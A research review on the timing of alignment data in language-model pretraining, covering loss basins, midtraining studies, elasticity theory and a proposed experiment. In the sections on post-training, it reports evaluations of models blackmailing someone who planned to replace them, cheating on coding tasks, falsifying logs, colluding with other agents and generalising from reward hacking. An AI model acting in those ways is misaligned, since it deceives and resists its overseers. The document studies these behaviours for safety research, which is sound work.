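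The finished models had an average barrier of 0.148 to their twins, only 3% of the barrier between models from different seeds. This is some of the most direct evidence for early commitment in a decoder, since a disturbance 2% of the way through training left the model close to its twin's basin. But a barrier of 0.148 still corresponds to a perplexity about 16% higher than expected from the ends of the line, so whether the twins share a basin depends on the threshold used.

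The result is much weaker evidence about alignment data, because a single sequence is 1,024 tokens, while documents making up 1% of the same run would be 25 million. At this dose, the content of the sequence had no detectable effect on where the model ended up, and random characters moved it as far as fluent prose did. Fifty steps after the change, the models predicted the prose passages slightly better than models that had not seen them, but by the end of training Speck and Shepard could no longer detect the difference. The inserted text disturbed training briefly, as the altered weights did in the butterfly experiments, rather than influencing it steadily.

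### New behaviour in the same basin

A model may not need to leave its basin to behave differently. Basins can be large. The altered GPT-2 models ended up 44% as far from their twins in weight space as models with different seeds were from each other, even though the barrier to their twins was low. Whether a model is polite, honest or willing to help with a crime also hardly affects the average loss that defines the basin.

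*Continuous Language Model Interpolation for Dynamic and Controllable Text Generation* (2024) fine-tuned copies of one language model towards opposite ends of several style attributes, using LoRA, a method that trains small additions to the weights. It then blended the two copies for each attribute in different proportions and scored the text that the blends produced. The attribute score changed smoothly as the proportions changed. The perplexity of every blend was between the values of the two fine-tuned models or better than both.

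There was therefore no ridge between two models with opposite styles. Perplexity between the two end values does not guarantee a barrier of exactly zero, because the loss could still rise above a straight line between the endpoint losses, but it can't exceed the loss of the worse endpoint. A developer could move this model from one style to its opposite without passing through a bad language model, so the basin did not fix its style.

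This experiment can't establish that every change in behaviour is as easy, because style is a mild example and LoRA restricts how the weights can change. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) is closer to alignment. It covers supervised safety fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation and unlearning (training a model away from unwanted answers), using small transformers and artificial instructions, with supporting tests on Llama models. All three methods made only minimal changes to the weights, and these changes acted specifically on unsafe inputs. Such small changes make it plausible that the model stays in its basin, but confirming this would require measuring the loss along the line between the weights before and after safety fine-tuning.

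The same measurement would help to interpret Tice and colleagues' experiment, in which late alignment documents cut misaligned choices in the base model from 44.7% to 0.9%. One could blend the weights of the models before and after the final continuation in varying proportions, and measure the loss on ordinary text and the rate of misaligned choices for each blend. The strict argument for acting early would fail whether or not the loss rose between the two models. If the loss stayed low while misaligned choices fell, the basin would not have determined this behaviour. If there were a ridge in the loss, late data would have moved the model out of its basin.

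### What a defender of early commitment can still claim

Late documents clearly alter a model's answers, but a defender of early commitment can still argue that the change is shallow. The model might arrive at its new answers in much the same way as before.

*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2022) gives this position its best support. The researchers added a small box to each CIFAR-10 image, whose position indicated the correct class. Networks trained on these images relied on the box, while networks trained on the original images relied on the pictured object. Both kinds did well on their own data. The researchers could easily find curved low-loss paths between the two kinds, but not straight ones, even after reordering the neurons to match.

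Lubana and colleagues conclude that two networks use different mechanisms if a barrier remains between them after accounting for such reorderings. They also warn that fine-tuning often leaves a network linearly connected to its starting point, so a network that first learned to rely on the box may still rely on it after fine-tuning on clean images. By analogy, a language model could learn from late documents to pick the aligned option in a described dilemma, but still draw on older expectations about AI when the situation looks different.

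The warning is weaker than the main result. A barrier between two models implies that they use different mechanisms, but models with no barrier between them may use the same mechanism or different ones. The style experiment shows that at least some outputs can change completely along a line with no barrier.

In further support, Hepburn and colleagues found that ResNets from the same basin gave the same wrong answer on about 20% of test images, compared with about 11% for ResNets with different initial weights. The comparison is biased towards this result because the same-basin group included blends of the same two networks, which are likely to resemble each other.

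The defender's best example is still the BERT models that scored almost the same on ordinary sentences and very differently on the trick ones. Alignment depends largely on behaviour in such unusual cases, which ordinary loss hardly constrains. It is reasonable to suspect that a model's basin influences this behaviour. But no experiment here shows that early pretraining determines a language model's basin, or that documents seen late in training cannot override the basin's influence.

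This weaker claim can be tested. If late documents change a model's answers but leave the older mechanism in place, further training on unrelated data should bring back the old behaviour more easily than in a model that saw such documents from the start, even if the two models behave equally well when pretraining ends.

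## What later training preserves and what it erases

People use models after post-training, and some fine-tune them again. Alignment documents that improve a base model are of little use if this later training undoes their effect. To find out whether the effects of early documents survive better than those of late ones, researchers would have to insert the same documents at different points, give all the models identical post-training that includes reinforcement learning, and compare the results. Some existing experiments apply reinforcement learning to models trained on late documents but have no early version for comparison, while others compare early and late data but stop before reinforcement learning.

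### Late documents and reasoning training

OpenAI's researchers started with a model that had finished standard pretraining and was about the size of the company's o4-mini reasoning model. They trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about AIs that choose well, about 340 million tokens, and a second copy on the same quantity about AIs that choose badly. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then had the same post-training, with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning problems. The researchers left out safety training because it could have strengthened or masked the documents' effect. The finished models were about equally good at difficult science questions and competitive programming.

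After all this training, the copy with aligned documents still scored highest on Tice and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, the copy with misaligned documents scored lowest, and the copy with neither scored in between. The gaps were smaller than in Tice and colleagues' models, and smaller on the textbook questions than on the article questions. All three copies also scored much higher than those models, which left less room for the documents to help.

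Seven chat tests were less like the documents. One used real ChatGPT conversations that tend to provoke deception, and another gave the model a chance to blackmail someone who planned to replace it. On five tests, the copy trained with aligned documents and the copy trained with misaligned ones scored about the same. The aligned copy did better on the blackmail test, but the misaligned copy did better on a benchmark of hard tradeoffs affecting human well-being. On every chat test, both did at least as well as the copy trained without either set.

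In the agentic tests, the researchers gave the models tasks and looked for covert rule-breaking and cheating on impossible coding problems. On average, the three copies did not differ significantly. The aligned copy scored best on tests for collusion between AI agents and for falsified logs, and worst on a test of verifying a long document.

OpenAI's researchers conclude that the effects tend to disappear with reasoning post-training, but the gap on the multiple-choice questions survived it. The finished models showed no difference in chat and agentic behaviour, and we can't tell why from their scores. Reinforcement learning during post-training may have removed an effect the documents once had on that behaviour, or the documents may never have had much effect so far from their own subject matter.

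Both kinds of documents improved some chat scores, so the researchers suggest that training on stories about alignment made the subject more salient to the models, however the stories ended. If alignment failures are salient to a model, it might need fewer examples to learn good behaviour during reinforcement learning. The researchers add that 340 million tokens may be too few, that other kinds of documents may work better, and that the documents may have made the models better at recognising tests rather than more aligned.

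The researchers suggest that the effects of earlier data might persist better through reinforcement learning, but their experiment can't test this because it added all the documents at one point. It shows that one set of late documents had little effect on realistic behaviour in one model, but not that the same documents would have had more effect if added earlier. The effects of other late documents, such as Kutasov and colleagues' constitution documents, have lasted longer, though the reinforcement learning in that case targeted harmlessness.

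### How little it takes to override late documents

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* used a simple invented task in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading runs. One set of documents described dispatchers who follow a charter for sharing work fairly, with no mention of cost. Another described dispatchers who maximise profit by choosing the cheapest crew. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of midtraining data for one principle or the other. After brief instruction tuning, they taught it the task with 8,192 examples in which both principles lead to the same choice of crew.

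In new cases where the principles disagreed, the charter model followed the charter 90% of the time and the profit model chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The researchers then repeated the last step with 164 of the examples (2%) replaced by ones that favoured the opposite principle. The charter model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit model chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time.

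In conversation, the charter model still recited and endorsed the charter about as often as before, but it had mostly stopped following it. A developer who only asked the model about its principles would not have noticed the change.

Reinforcement learning weakened the documents' influence even without contrary examples. The team tested this on a smaller model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, again using cases where both principles agreed. With supervised examples, the charter documents gave a 34% uplift over a control model. With reinforcement learning and no written reasoning, the uplift was 8%, and both models came to prefer the cheapest crew. When the model wrote out its reasoning, it often considered the charter's rules, sometimes quoting them word for word, but still chose the cheapest crew. The researchers could not tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

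The team trained only one model for most conditions, and choosing crews is very different from deciding whether to deceive a user. Still, real post-training data probably contains many examples that conflict slightly with a developer's stated principles, and if 2% is enough to reverse a preference, late documents are a weak safeguard against such errors. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested whether late documents could keep a model that learned to cheat from becoming misaligned more broadly. The documents, about 200 million tokens, presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The experiment started from Llama 3.3 70B, which was already instruction-tuned, and according to the paper's subtitle the documents did not prevent the wider misalignment. Neither project compared late documents with early ones, so this fragility may not be specific to late data.

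### The same reflections early and late

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a fair comparison of different times for introducing alignment data. The researchers inserted short comments into about 10% of the documents in a 500-billion-token corpus. In each comment, an AI assistant reflects in the first person on the text so far, in light of a written constitution. For example, it might judge a harmful passage and cite the relevant article of the constitution.

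One model with three billion parameters was trained on these reflections throughout pretraining, and another only in midtraining, which here means the final stage of pretraining, when the learning rate falls. When the annotated documents reappeared in midtraining, the team computed the loss only on the reflections, so both models were trained to predict the same set of tokens. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the model given documents throughout was trained on about eleven times as many alignment tokens as the midtraining model.

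All the models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning on 300,000 conversations. Afterwards, the early model chose the risky action in dilemmas about AI behaviour 19 percentage points less often than the late model, which did no better than a model trained without any reflections. The early model also scored 14 points higher on the harder questions about the constitution. But the late model was at least as good at resisting jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into complying with harmful requests.

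These results support early insertion more strongly than those of Tice and colleagues, who found misalignment rates after post-training of 13.2% with early documents and 15.2% with very late ones. Scale may be part of the reason, since the gap on the dilemmas was only about 4 points in Minder and colleagues' smaller experiment, which trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens. It is too soon to say that the advantage of early data will keep growing, because the comparison covers only two sizes and both model size and data changed between them.

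The early advantage on the dilemmas also depended on the fine-tuning data, appearing only when the answers were written in the voice of the same reflective assistant. Minder and colleagues think post-training has to connect the assistant to the character the model learned in pretraining. In another test, they removed every fine-tuning example that cited a particular article of the constitution. The early model still cited that article at about 21% of its usual rate, while a model trained without reflections never did. Some of what the model learned in pretraining thus reached the finished assistant without a direct reminder.

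The team then trained the finished models on 60,000 examples of educational chemistry text. All of them became less aligned on the dilemmas and the constitution questions, but those with early reflections stayed more aligned than the others. Early reflections did not clearly protect refusals. On one set of harmful requests, the attack success rate rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model. Adding 3,000 safety examples from the original fine-tuning data to the chemistry text brought the rate back to about 2% for every model and restored most of the lost alignment on the other tests.

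This is nearly the durability test that a defender of early commitment needs. However, the early models were already well ahead before the chemistry training, so staying ahead doesn't show that they lost less of what they had learned. Sam and colleagues' results after fine-tuning on GSM8K are also inconclusive, because the best starting point depended on how the model generated text.

Minder and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning, and they list whether the effect survives it as an open problem. A 2026 funding proposal on Manifund, a site where donors fund projects, describes a more direct test. The applicants would intervene at 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100% of a 500-billion-token run, then put every model through supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. The whole project would cost about $773,000, mostly because each early intervention requires repeating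 the rest of pretraining. It would still only partly answer the question, because the part with reinforcement learning inserts preference data through post-training methods, and ordinary documents appear only in a cheaper part that stops at fine-tuning.

### The pull of pretraining

The fragility of late changes may have a more general cause. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that models tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining, because pretraining involves so much more data. They call this tendency elasticity and derive it from data compression:

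1. A model that predicts text well can also compress it. If the model gives a token probability $p$, a standard coding method needs about $-\log_2 p$ bits to store that token, so a lower training loss means a shorter file.
2. Pretraining, alignment and later fine-tuning can therefore be treated as compressing three datasets with one model of limited size.
3. The probabilities that compress the combined data best follow its overall frequencies, in which each dataset counts in proportion to its size.
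4. Adding a small new dataset shifts these frequencies. The shift affects compression of the small alignment dataset much more than compression of the huge pretraining dataset.

Let $D_1$ be the pretraining data, $D_2$ the alignment data and $D_3$ the new data, and let $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ measure how well the model compresses the first two. Ji and colleagues derive

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl}=\Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right),\qquad k=\frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|},\qquad l=\frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|},$$

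where $\Theta$ means "equal up to a constant factor". With a trillion tokens of pretraining data and 100 million of alignment data, $k$ is 10,000, so performance on the alignment data would change roughly 10,000 times as fast. The researchers compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches the weak spring much further than the stiff one.

The derivation assumes a statistical distribution for the data, which Ji and colleagues name as its main theoretical limitation. The paper's definitions are also inconsistent in a way that affects the direction of the result. Ji and colleagues subtract the compressed length from a constant, which should make higher values of $\gamma$ better, but they describe lower values as better.

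The argument also leaves out the order of the training data, which is a more important limitation for the question of timing. The combined frequencies are the same whether the alignment documents come first or last. If the theory were exactly right, moving the documents to the start of pretraining would not protect them, but adding more of them would. Order does matter in real training, since the latest documents had the largest effect in Tice and colleagues' base models.

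Ji and colleagues tested two predictions. The first, called resistance, is that moving a model away from its pretrained behaviour is harder than moving it back. They fine-tuned Llama models on one of three datasets and saved checkpoints after each third of the data. They then trained earlier checkpoints on answers generated by later ones, and vice versa. Training later checkpoints on earlier answers gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, although the differences ranged from nearly 0.1 down to 0.0002.

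This is weak evidence for a pull towards pretraining. The two directions use different answers, and the earlier checkpoint's answers may be easier to predict. The later checkpoint has also already passed through the state it has to imitate, while the earlier one has to learn something new.

The second prediction, rebound, is that more thoroughly aligned models revert faster. The team fine-tuned Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe answers, then on between 100 and 2,000 examples of unsafe ones. They did the same with positive and negative film reviews. Models trained on more safe or positive examples started out better, but they declined faster and ended up worse after training on unsafe or negative ones. The decline was steep at first and then levelled off, which the researchers interpret as a model returning to its pretrained behaviour and staying there.

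Rebound increased with model size across Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, and with the amount of pretraining across TinyLlama checkpoints from 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens. If both trends continued, alignment added after pretraining would become more fragile as developers trained larger models on more data. But the largest Qwen model tested had 7 billion parameters, and Ji and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested elasticity systematically across the whole of pretraining and alignment.

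*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) adopts this framework, explaining that the further alignment moves a model from its pretrained state, the more strongly the model is pulled back. Results with harmless data are less consistent with this explanation. Under the theory, training on any small new dataset should damage alignment first, and Minder and colleagues' chemistry training did weaken it. Yet Tice and colleagues' models mostly kept their post-training misalignment rates through 728 million tokens of benign fine-tuning. The rebound tests also trained models on unsafe answers, which directly pushes them towards giving such answers, so alignment could decline quickly without any pull from pretraining.

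Ji and colleagues suggest cleaning the pretraining data as a remedy, though they consider it too expensive. If models do return to what pretraining taught them, a developer would want pretraining to teach acceptable behaviour. This is an argument for changing the pretraining data as a whole rather than its first few per cent.

### Early reasoning data

In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) tested whether fine-tuning can make up for reasoning data missing from pretraining. They trained four models with 8 billion parameters from scratch on a trillion tokens. One was trained only on general text, mathematics and code. For the other three, 20% of the data was questions with worked answers, drawn from a large and varied collection, a small collection with long, careful solutions, or both.

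The table compares the average accuracy, in per cent, of the model without reasoning data and the model with the combined data. Both had the same fine-tuning on the careful solutions, then the same reinforcement learning.

| Stage | No reasoning data in pretraining | Combined reasoning data |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 52.7 | 64.1 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 29.9 | 51.0 |
| After reinforcement learning | 37.9 | 56.7 |

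The benchmarks changed between stages and became harder after pretraining, so a lower score at a later stage doesn't mean that a model got worse. For the same reason, the scores can't establish Akter and colleagues' claim that the advantage widens at every stage, though they do show that it was still large at the end.

The researchers doubled the first model's fine-tuning data to see whether it could catch up. Its average rose to 34.0, still below the 37.3 of the weakest model with reasoning data in pretraining. The paper reports a gain of 7.4 points from doubling, but that starts from 26.6, which appears to be an average over several fine-tuning datasets. Compared with the score in the table, the gain is about 4 points.

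The early advantage did not survive all fine-tuning. The models pretrained with reasoning data averaged about 31 after fine-tuning on large collections of mixed quality, compared with 45 after fine-tuning on the careful solutions. An average of 31 is hardly better than what the model pretrained without reasoning data achieved with good fine-tuning, and the results in mathematics and science are worse.

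The result may not carry over to alignment. The models with reasoning data saw about 200 billion tokens of it in pretraining, probably more than the extra fine-tuning examples contained, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of timing from the effect of quantity. No model received the reasoning data only at the end of pretraining, when laboratories add alignment documents. Reasoning also takes extensive practice, whereas Kutasov and colleagues greatly reduced one kind of misalignment with 3 million tokens. An alignment intervention may need only to change how a model uses abilities it already has.

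One result may transfer better. Adding the careful solutions to the varied collection made no difference to the average score straight after pretraining, but raised it by 4.25 points after fine-tuning. Early data can therefore have effects that don't show up in the base model, so alignment researchers who test only base models to decide when to add data could choose the wrong time. Tice and colleagues' rankings, which reversed after post-training, also suggest this.

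### Longer pretraining and fragile models

Alignment data added at the end of pretraining changes a model that has already trained for a long time. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that such models can be more fragile. They fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of conversations for training assistants. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. After fine-tuning, it was up to 3% worse on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2% worse on standard benchmarks. The researchers did not see this reversal in a 7-billion-parameter model, at least up to 3 trillion tokens.

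The public checkpoints differed in both learning rate and training length, so the team trained its own models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, and reduced the learning rate to zero by the end of every run. The team then added random noise of a fixed size to the finished weights. The longer a model had trained, the more this noise damaged its predictions of ordinary web text. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate also did more damage to models that had trained longer. Smaller learning rates reduced the damage but sometimes left the model worse at the new task.

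Springer and colleagues explain this with a simple linear network that learns the features of its data one at a time, strongest first. If $\sigma_n$ is the strength of the $n$th feature, $d$ the number of features and $\gamma$ the size of the noise, then learning that feature changes the expected loss of the noisy network by at least

$$(2d\gamma^2-\sigma_n)\,\sigma_n.$$

Each new feature improves the network but also adds something that the noise can disrupt. Once the features are weak enough that $\sigma_n<2d\gamma^2$, the expression is positive, and further pretraining makes the noisy network worse.

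This could also explain Ji and colleagues' result with TinyLlama. A model that has trained for longer may change faster under negative fine-tuning because it is more sensitive to any change, even if nothing pulls it back towards pretraining. This sensitivity less easily explains why rebound increased with model size, since the 7-billion-parameter model in Springer and colleagues' tests was the one that showed no reversal.

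This kind of fragility affects both early and late alignment data. Adding documents after very long pretraining might do more damage to a model's general abilities. But later changes can also disrupt what the model learned from early documents, and a longer run would leave that learning more exposed too. Springer and colleagues measured general ability and text prediction, not refusals or honesty, and they varied the length of pretraining rather than the position of any data within it. Their results give developers a reason to keep later changes small, whenever they add the alignment data.

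## What the timing experiments do not separate

To show that early training decides how a model behaves, a study would need a model that trained on safety data only early on. Neither of the two main timing studies includes one. In Sam and colleagues' runs, once the safety data starts, it continues to the last token. Tice and colleagues added their documents throughout the run, in midtraining only or in a final continuation, so all of their models were still training on them when base training ended. If a model from either study behaves well, the last few billion tokens may be responsible. Minder and colleagues matched the number of training tokens more carefully, but their early model also kept training on reflections throughout pretraining.

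Memorisation researchers have trained early-only models. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into particular halves or quarters of the training data of six models with a billion parameters each. The models could forget text that stopped appearing, so Wei and colleagues recommend placing sensitive text early. If alignment documents worked like memorised passages, the start of training would be the worst place for them. But the stack and speech experiments found longer-lasting traces, so these results don't show what would happen to alignment documents.

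### What changes along with the starting point

Sam and colleagues' models trained on the mixture with safety data for 600, 480 or 240 billion tokens, depending on whether they started on it at 0%, 20% or 60% of the run, so a later start always meant a smaller dose. If the model that started at 20% is safer than the one that started at 0%, the reason may be the later start or the 120 billion fewer tokens of the mixture. The team replies that safety doesn't rise steadily with dose. This rules out the theory that more safety data is always safer, but not the theory that it helps up to a point and then does harm.

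Their capability results have the same ambiguity. Average scores on seven benchmarks were 37.2% for the start at 0%, 36.7% at 20%, 35.6% at 60% and 36.1% for the control. Sam and colleagues attribute the slight advantage of early starts to the quality of the synthetic text, which would make it an effect of dose, but an effect of timing would fit the scores equally well.

Several things change at once in Tice and colleagues' experiment. The table is calculated from their token counts and training settings, assuming the documents were spread evenly within each stage. "Average age" is the number of training tokens between the average alignment token and the end of base training.

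| Documents added | Alignment tokens | Share of data while present | Average age | Peak learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 1% | 278 billion | 0.0003, then 0.000225 |
| Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 1% | 25 billion | 0.000225 |
| Final continuation | 0.5 billion | 50% | 0.5 billion | 0.000225 |

The model with documents throughout had eleven times the dose of each of the other two. The two late models had equal doses, but their density, measured in alignment tokens per update, differed by a factor of 50. In midtraining, each of some 12,000 updates included about 42,000 alignment tokens. In the final continuation, each of about 240 updates included about 2.1 million, with far less ordinary text to move the weights in other directions. The continuation's lower misalignment rate could therefore come from density, recency or both.

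The advantage also disappeared when Tice and colleagues started from filtered data. The resulting base models chose the misaligned action on 2.3% of article questions after midtraining with aligned documents and on 2.8% after the final continuation. Both rates were so close to zero that there was little room for a difference.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* varied the dose from 1 million to 1 billion tokens on three base models, always mixing the documents with an equal amount of ordinary text. This kept density fixed while the dose changed, but the experiment only covered documents added after pretraining. Isolating density would require spreading a fixed dose over different lengths of training.

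Recency may matter for reasons other than forgetting, because a model may respond differently to newer material even when it remembers older material equally well. *Fresh in memory* (2025) fine-tuned a model on six datasets in turn. The model's activations were then ordered along one direction by how recently it had trained on the data, with the most recent data at one end and data it had never seen at the other. This order remained after further training on all six datasets mixed together, which is hard to explain if the direction only reflects how recently the model saw each one.

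The learning rate also varied in Tice and colleagues' runs. It fell from 0.0003 to 0.000012 during pretraining, then rose nearly nineteenfold at the start of midtraining before falling to zero. An alignment document near the end of pretraining therefore changed the weights much less than the same document early in midtraining. Weighting each token by the average learning rate of its stage raises the exposure of the model with documents throughout from eleven to about fifteen times that of the midtraining model. The rise in learning rate may also have made it easier for later data to overwrite what the model had already learned.

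Neither team repeated its pretraining runs with different random seeds, so no error bar in either study measures how much results vary between runs of the same recipe. In Tice and colleagues' study, the models given documents throughout pretraining also received the ordinary data in a different order from the baseline. The team says this may have affected capability scores.

### Responsiveness and forgetting

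A small model shows why measurements at the end of training are hard to interpret. Suppose that training has $T$ equal periods and that the final effect of the alignment data is a sum over them:

$$E=\sum_{t=1}^{T} d_t\,r_t\,k_{T-t}.$$

Here $d_t$ is the dose in period $t$, $r_t$ is responsiveness (the immediate effect of one unit of data), and $k_{T-t}$ is retention (the share of that effect left after $T-t$ further periods). The early view implies that responsiveness falls during training and that retention is high, since fast forgetting would favour late data.

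Suppose two imaginary networks are trained over a period divided into four equal quarters. Network A is equally responsive throughout and forgets nothing. Network B becomes half as responsive each quarter, and in each later quarter it loses half of what remains of any earlier effect. The table uses invented numbers to show the effect of one unit of data in a single quarter.

| Quarter with the data | A, immediately | A, at the end | B, immediately | B, at the end |
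|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 4 | 32 | 4 |
| Second | 4 | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| Third | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Fourth | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The two networks are indistinguishable at the end of training. Starting the data in a given quarter and continuing to the end, as Sam and colleagues did, doesn't separate them either, because both networks give 16 for a start in the first quarter and 8 for a start in the third. But if training went on for another quarter with ordinary data, A would keep the whole effect and B would lose half of it.

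An earlier window always comes with a longer delay before the test. Separating the effect of timing from the effect of delay requires testing different windows after the same delay, and the same window after different delays. When the data comes in the first quarter of training, the effect one quarter later is 4 in A and 16 in B. When it comes in the third quarter, the effect one quarter later is 4 in both. B's drop from 16 to 4 between these windows shows that it becomes less responsive to the data as training proceeds. Its drop from 32 to 16 in the quarter after the first window shows that it also forgets.

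A real training run shows the same cancellation. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the 50-billion-token midtraining stage of OLMo 2 1B. They formed 7,814 pairs of similar documents, randomly chose one from each pair, and inserted it in place of ordinary training text. The original run, with the same seed and otherwise identical data, was the untreated control. They measured how much more probable the inserted document became than its held-out partner, in nats per token (the natural-logarithm unit usually used for loss).

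Documents inserted early had almost the same effect at the end of training as documents inserted late, but checkpoints saved every 1,000 updates showed that the model had lost most of the early documents' initial effect. For documents inserted before update 4,000, the effect peaked at 0.0843 and 21% of it remained at the end. For those inserted after update 20,000, it peaked at 0.0217 and 82% remained. Multiplying the peak by the fraction remaining gives about 0.018 in both cases. Banaei and colleagues point out that the final results alone would suggest that the model forgets nothing.

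The effect faded quickly, falling on average to 39% of its peak after 4,000 to 6,000 updates, or roughly 8 to 13 billion tokens. The true losses are probably larger, because the first checkpoint after an insertion came about 495 updates late on average and missed the real peak. Banaei and colleagues attribute the falling peaks to the learning rate's steady decline to zero, though they can't separate its effect from that of the document's place in the data. With a different learning-rate schedule, the two trends might not cancel.

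In the same study, repeating a document up to 32 times increased its effect almost exactly in proportion to the number of repetitions, as the additive model assumes. But these experiments measured how well a model predicts particular documents. A few thousand documents with a common message might still affect behaviour long after the model can no longer reproduce their wording, or those after the first few hundred might have no further effect.

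### Where the additive model fails

No choice of responsiveness and retention can explain how Tice and colleagues' base models behaved. The model with documents throughout had the same midtraining documents as the midtraining-only model, plus 5 billion tokens in pretraining. Its sum therefore contains every term in the other model's sum and some extra ones, so it must be larger if each extra document helps even slightly. With diminishing returns, the extra documents might add almost nothing, but they still shouldn't reduce the effect.

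In fact, the midtraining-only models moved further in all six comparisons. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices.

| Documents and base data | Articles, throughout | Articles, midtraining only | Textbook, throughout | Textbook, midtraining only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned, unfiltered | 9.2 | 6.0 | 5.9 | 4.3 |
| Aligned, filtered | 4.2 | 2.3 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| Misaligned, unfiltered | 50.8 | 67.2 | 40.1 | 59.8 |

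These are only three pairs of models, each tested on two sets of questions. If chance decided which model in each pair moved further, all three pairs would agree a quarter of the time. The gaps of two or three points between the aligned models could easily be variation between runs. The gaps of 16 and 20 points between the misaligned models are harder to explain that way, since van der Wal and colleagues found that most models trained with different seeds reached similar average accuracy. But accuracy on science questions may be more stable across seeds than the choice between an aligned and a misaligned action.

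The other explanation is that early exposure weakens the effect of later exposure. A model that has trained on 5 billion tokens of these documents already predicts similar ones well, so they change its weights less. If ordinary text meanwhile erodes the documents' effect on the model's choices but not its familiarity with their style, the model would learn little from more of them in midtraining and wouldn't regain the lost effect. Tice and colleagues did not test this, but it would fit the drop in misalignment in the model given misaligned documents throughout training, which they could not explain.

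*Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) provides a more exact way to describe such interactions. It estimates how a single training example $z$ at step $t$ changes the final weights:

$$\eta_t\big(I-M^{(t)}\big)\nabla\ell(\theta_t,z).$$

The learning rate $\eta_t$ times the gradient $\nabla\ell(\theta_t,z)$ is the change the example makes when the model trains on it, which corresponds to responsiveness. The identity matrix $I$ leaves that change as it is, and $M^{(t)}$ corrects for the effect of all later steps, which corresponds to retention. The gradient depends on the current weights $\theta_t$, and therefore on everything the model has already learned. The correction depends on which data comes afterwards. The additive model ignores both dependencies by giving each period a fixed responsiveness and a fixed rate of forgetting.

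Other studies show little sign of lasting harm from early exposure. Minder and colleagues trained a further model on their reflections throughout pretraining and again in midtraining. After fine-tuning, it matched the early model's advantage on constitution questions and dilemmas and, like the late model, resisted jailbreaks better than the early model did. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026), models with 135 million parameters retained post-training data better through later fine-tuning if some of that data had already appeared in pretraining.

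Both results come from models that had further training after the late exposure. Tice and colleagues' aligned models fit the same pattern, since the model with documents throughout overtook the midtraining-only model after post-training. Early documents might weaken the immediate effect of later ones while making the result more durable. This is a guess, because each recipe was run only once.

### A design that would separate the explanations

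A better experiment would give each model the same dose in a short window, vary the window's position, and vary the delay before testing independently. It could work as follows:

1. Train a model on ordinary text at a constant learning rate after warm-up, saving checkpoints. This is the untreated run.
2. Branch off treated siblings at 0, 100, 200 and 300 billion tokens after warm-up. For the next 20 billion tokens, replace 2.5% of the text with alignment documents, for a dose of 500 million tokens.
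3. Return each sibling to ordinary text for 20 billion tokens, and continue a copy to 200 billion.
4. At each of these points, lower the learning rate to zero over 10 billion tokens, with no alignment documents. Do the same to the untreated run at the matching points.
5. Give one more model both the first and the last window, to test whether early exposure changes the effect of later exposure.
6. Put all the finished models through identical post-training, including reinforcement learning, and test them before and after.
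7. Repeat everything with at least three seeds.

With a constant learning rate, the model trains on a document at the same rate in every window, and every model ends with the same short decay. Developers usually lower the rate during training, so a clear result would need to be checked under a normal schedule. The treated models also stop at different points in the run, so they differ in general ability. Each therefore needs to be compared with an otherwise identical untreated model that stops at the same point.

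For the extra model in step 5, the interaction is

$$I_{\text{both}}=E_{\text{both}}-E_{\text{early}}-E_{\text{late}},$$

where each $E$ is the difference from the untreated sibling at the same point. To make the comparison fair, the early-only model should continue to that point too. A value of zero means that the effects simply add up. A negative value can mean diminishing returns, but if the model with both windows does worse than the late-only model, early exposure has interfered with later learning.

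Behaviour needs testing on scenarios that no training document describes. A coin toss could assign each scenario to the documents or to the test, as in Banaei and colleagues' experiment with arXiv papers. The papers they never inserted also became more probable, by 0.0421 nats per token, because the model had trained on similar papers. Being in the training data added only a further 0.0232. Alignment documents are meant to produce this kind of spillover, although it is a nuisance in memorisation research.

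The researchers would also measure the loss barrier between each treated model and its untreated sibling. Pairs tested after the same delay would have trained separately for the same number of tokens, so those that split later would have had as much time to drift apart as those that split earlier. Measuring barriers and behaviour on the same models would show whether a change of basin predicts a change in behaviour.

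Each seed needs about 1.9 trillion tokens of base training, and three seeds need 5.6 trillion, excluding the longer early-only continuation in the interaction test. At the speed of Sam and colleagues' runs, base training for a 1.7-billion-parameter model would take 43,000 to 51,000 GPU-hours. That would cost $76,000 to $88,000 at the $1.75 per hour that Tice and colleagues assume. Continuing the early-only models would add about an eighth, and post-training would cost extra.

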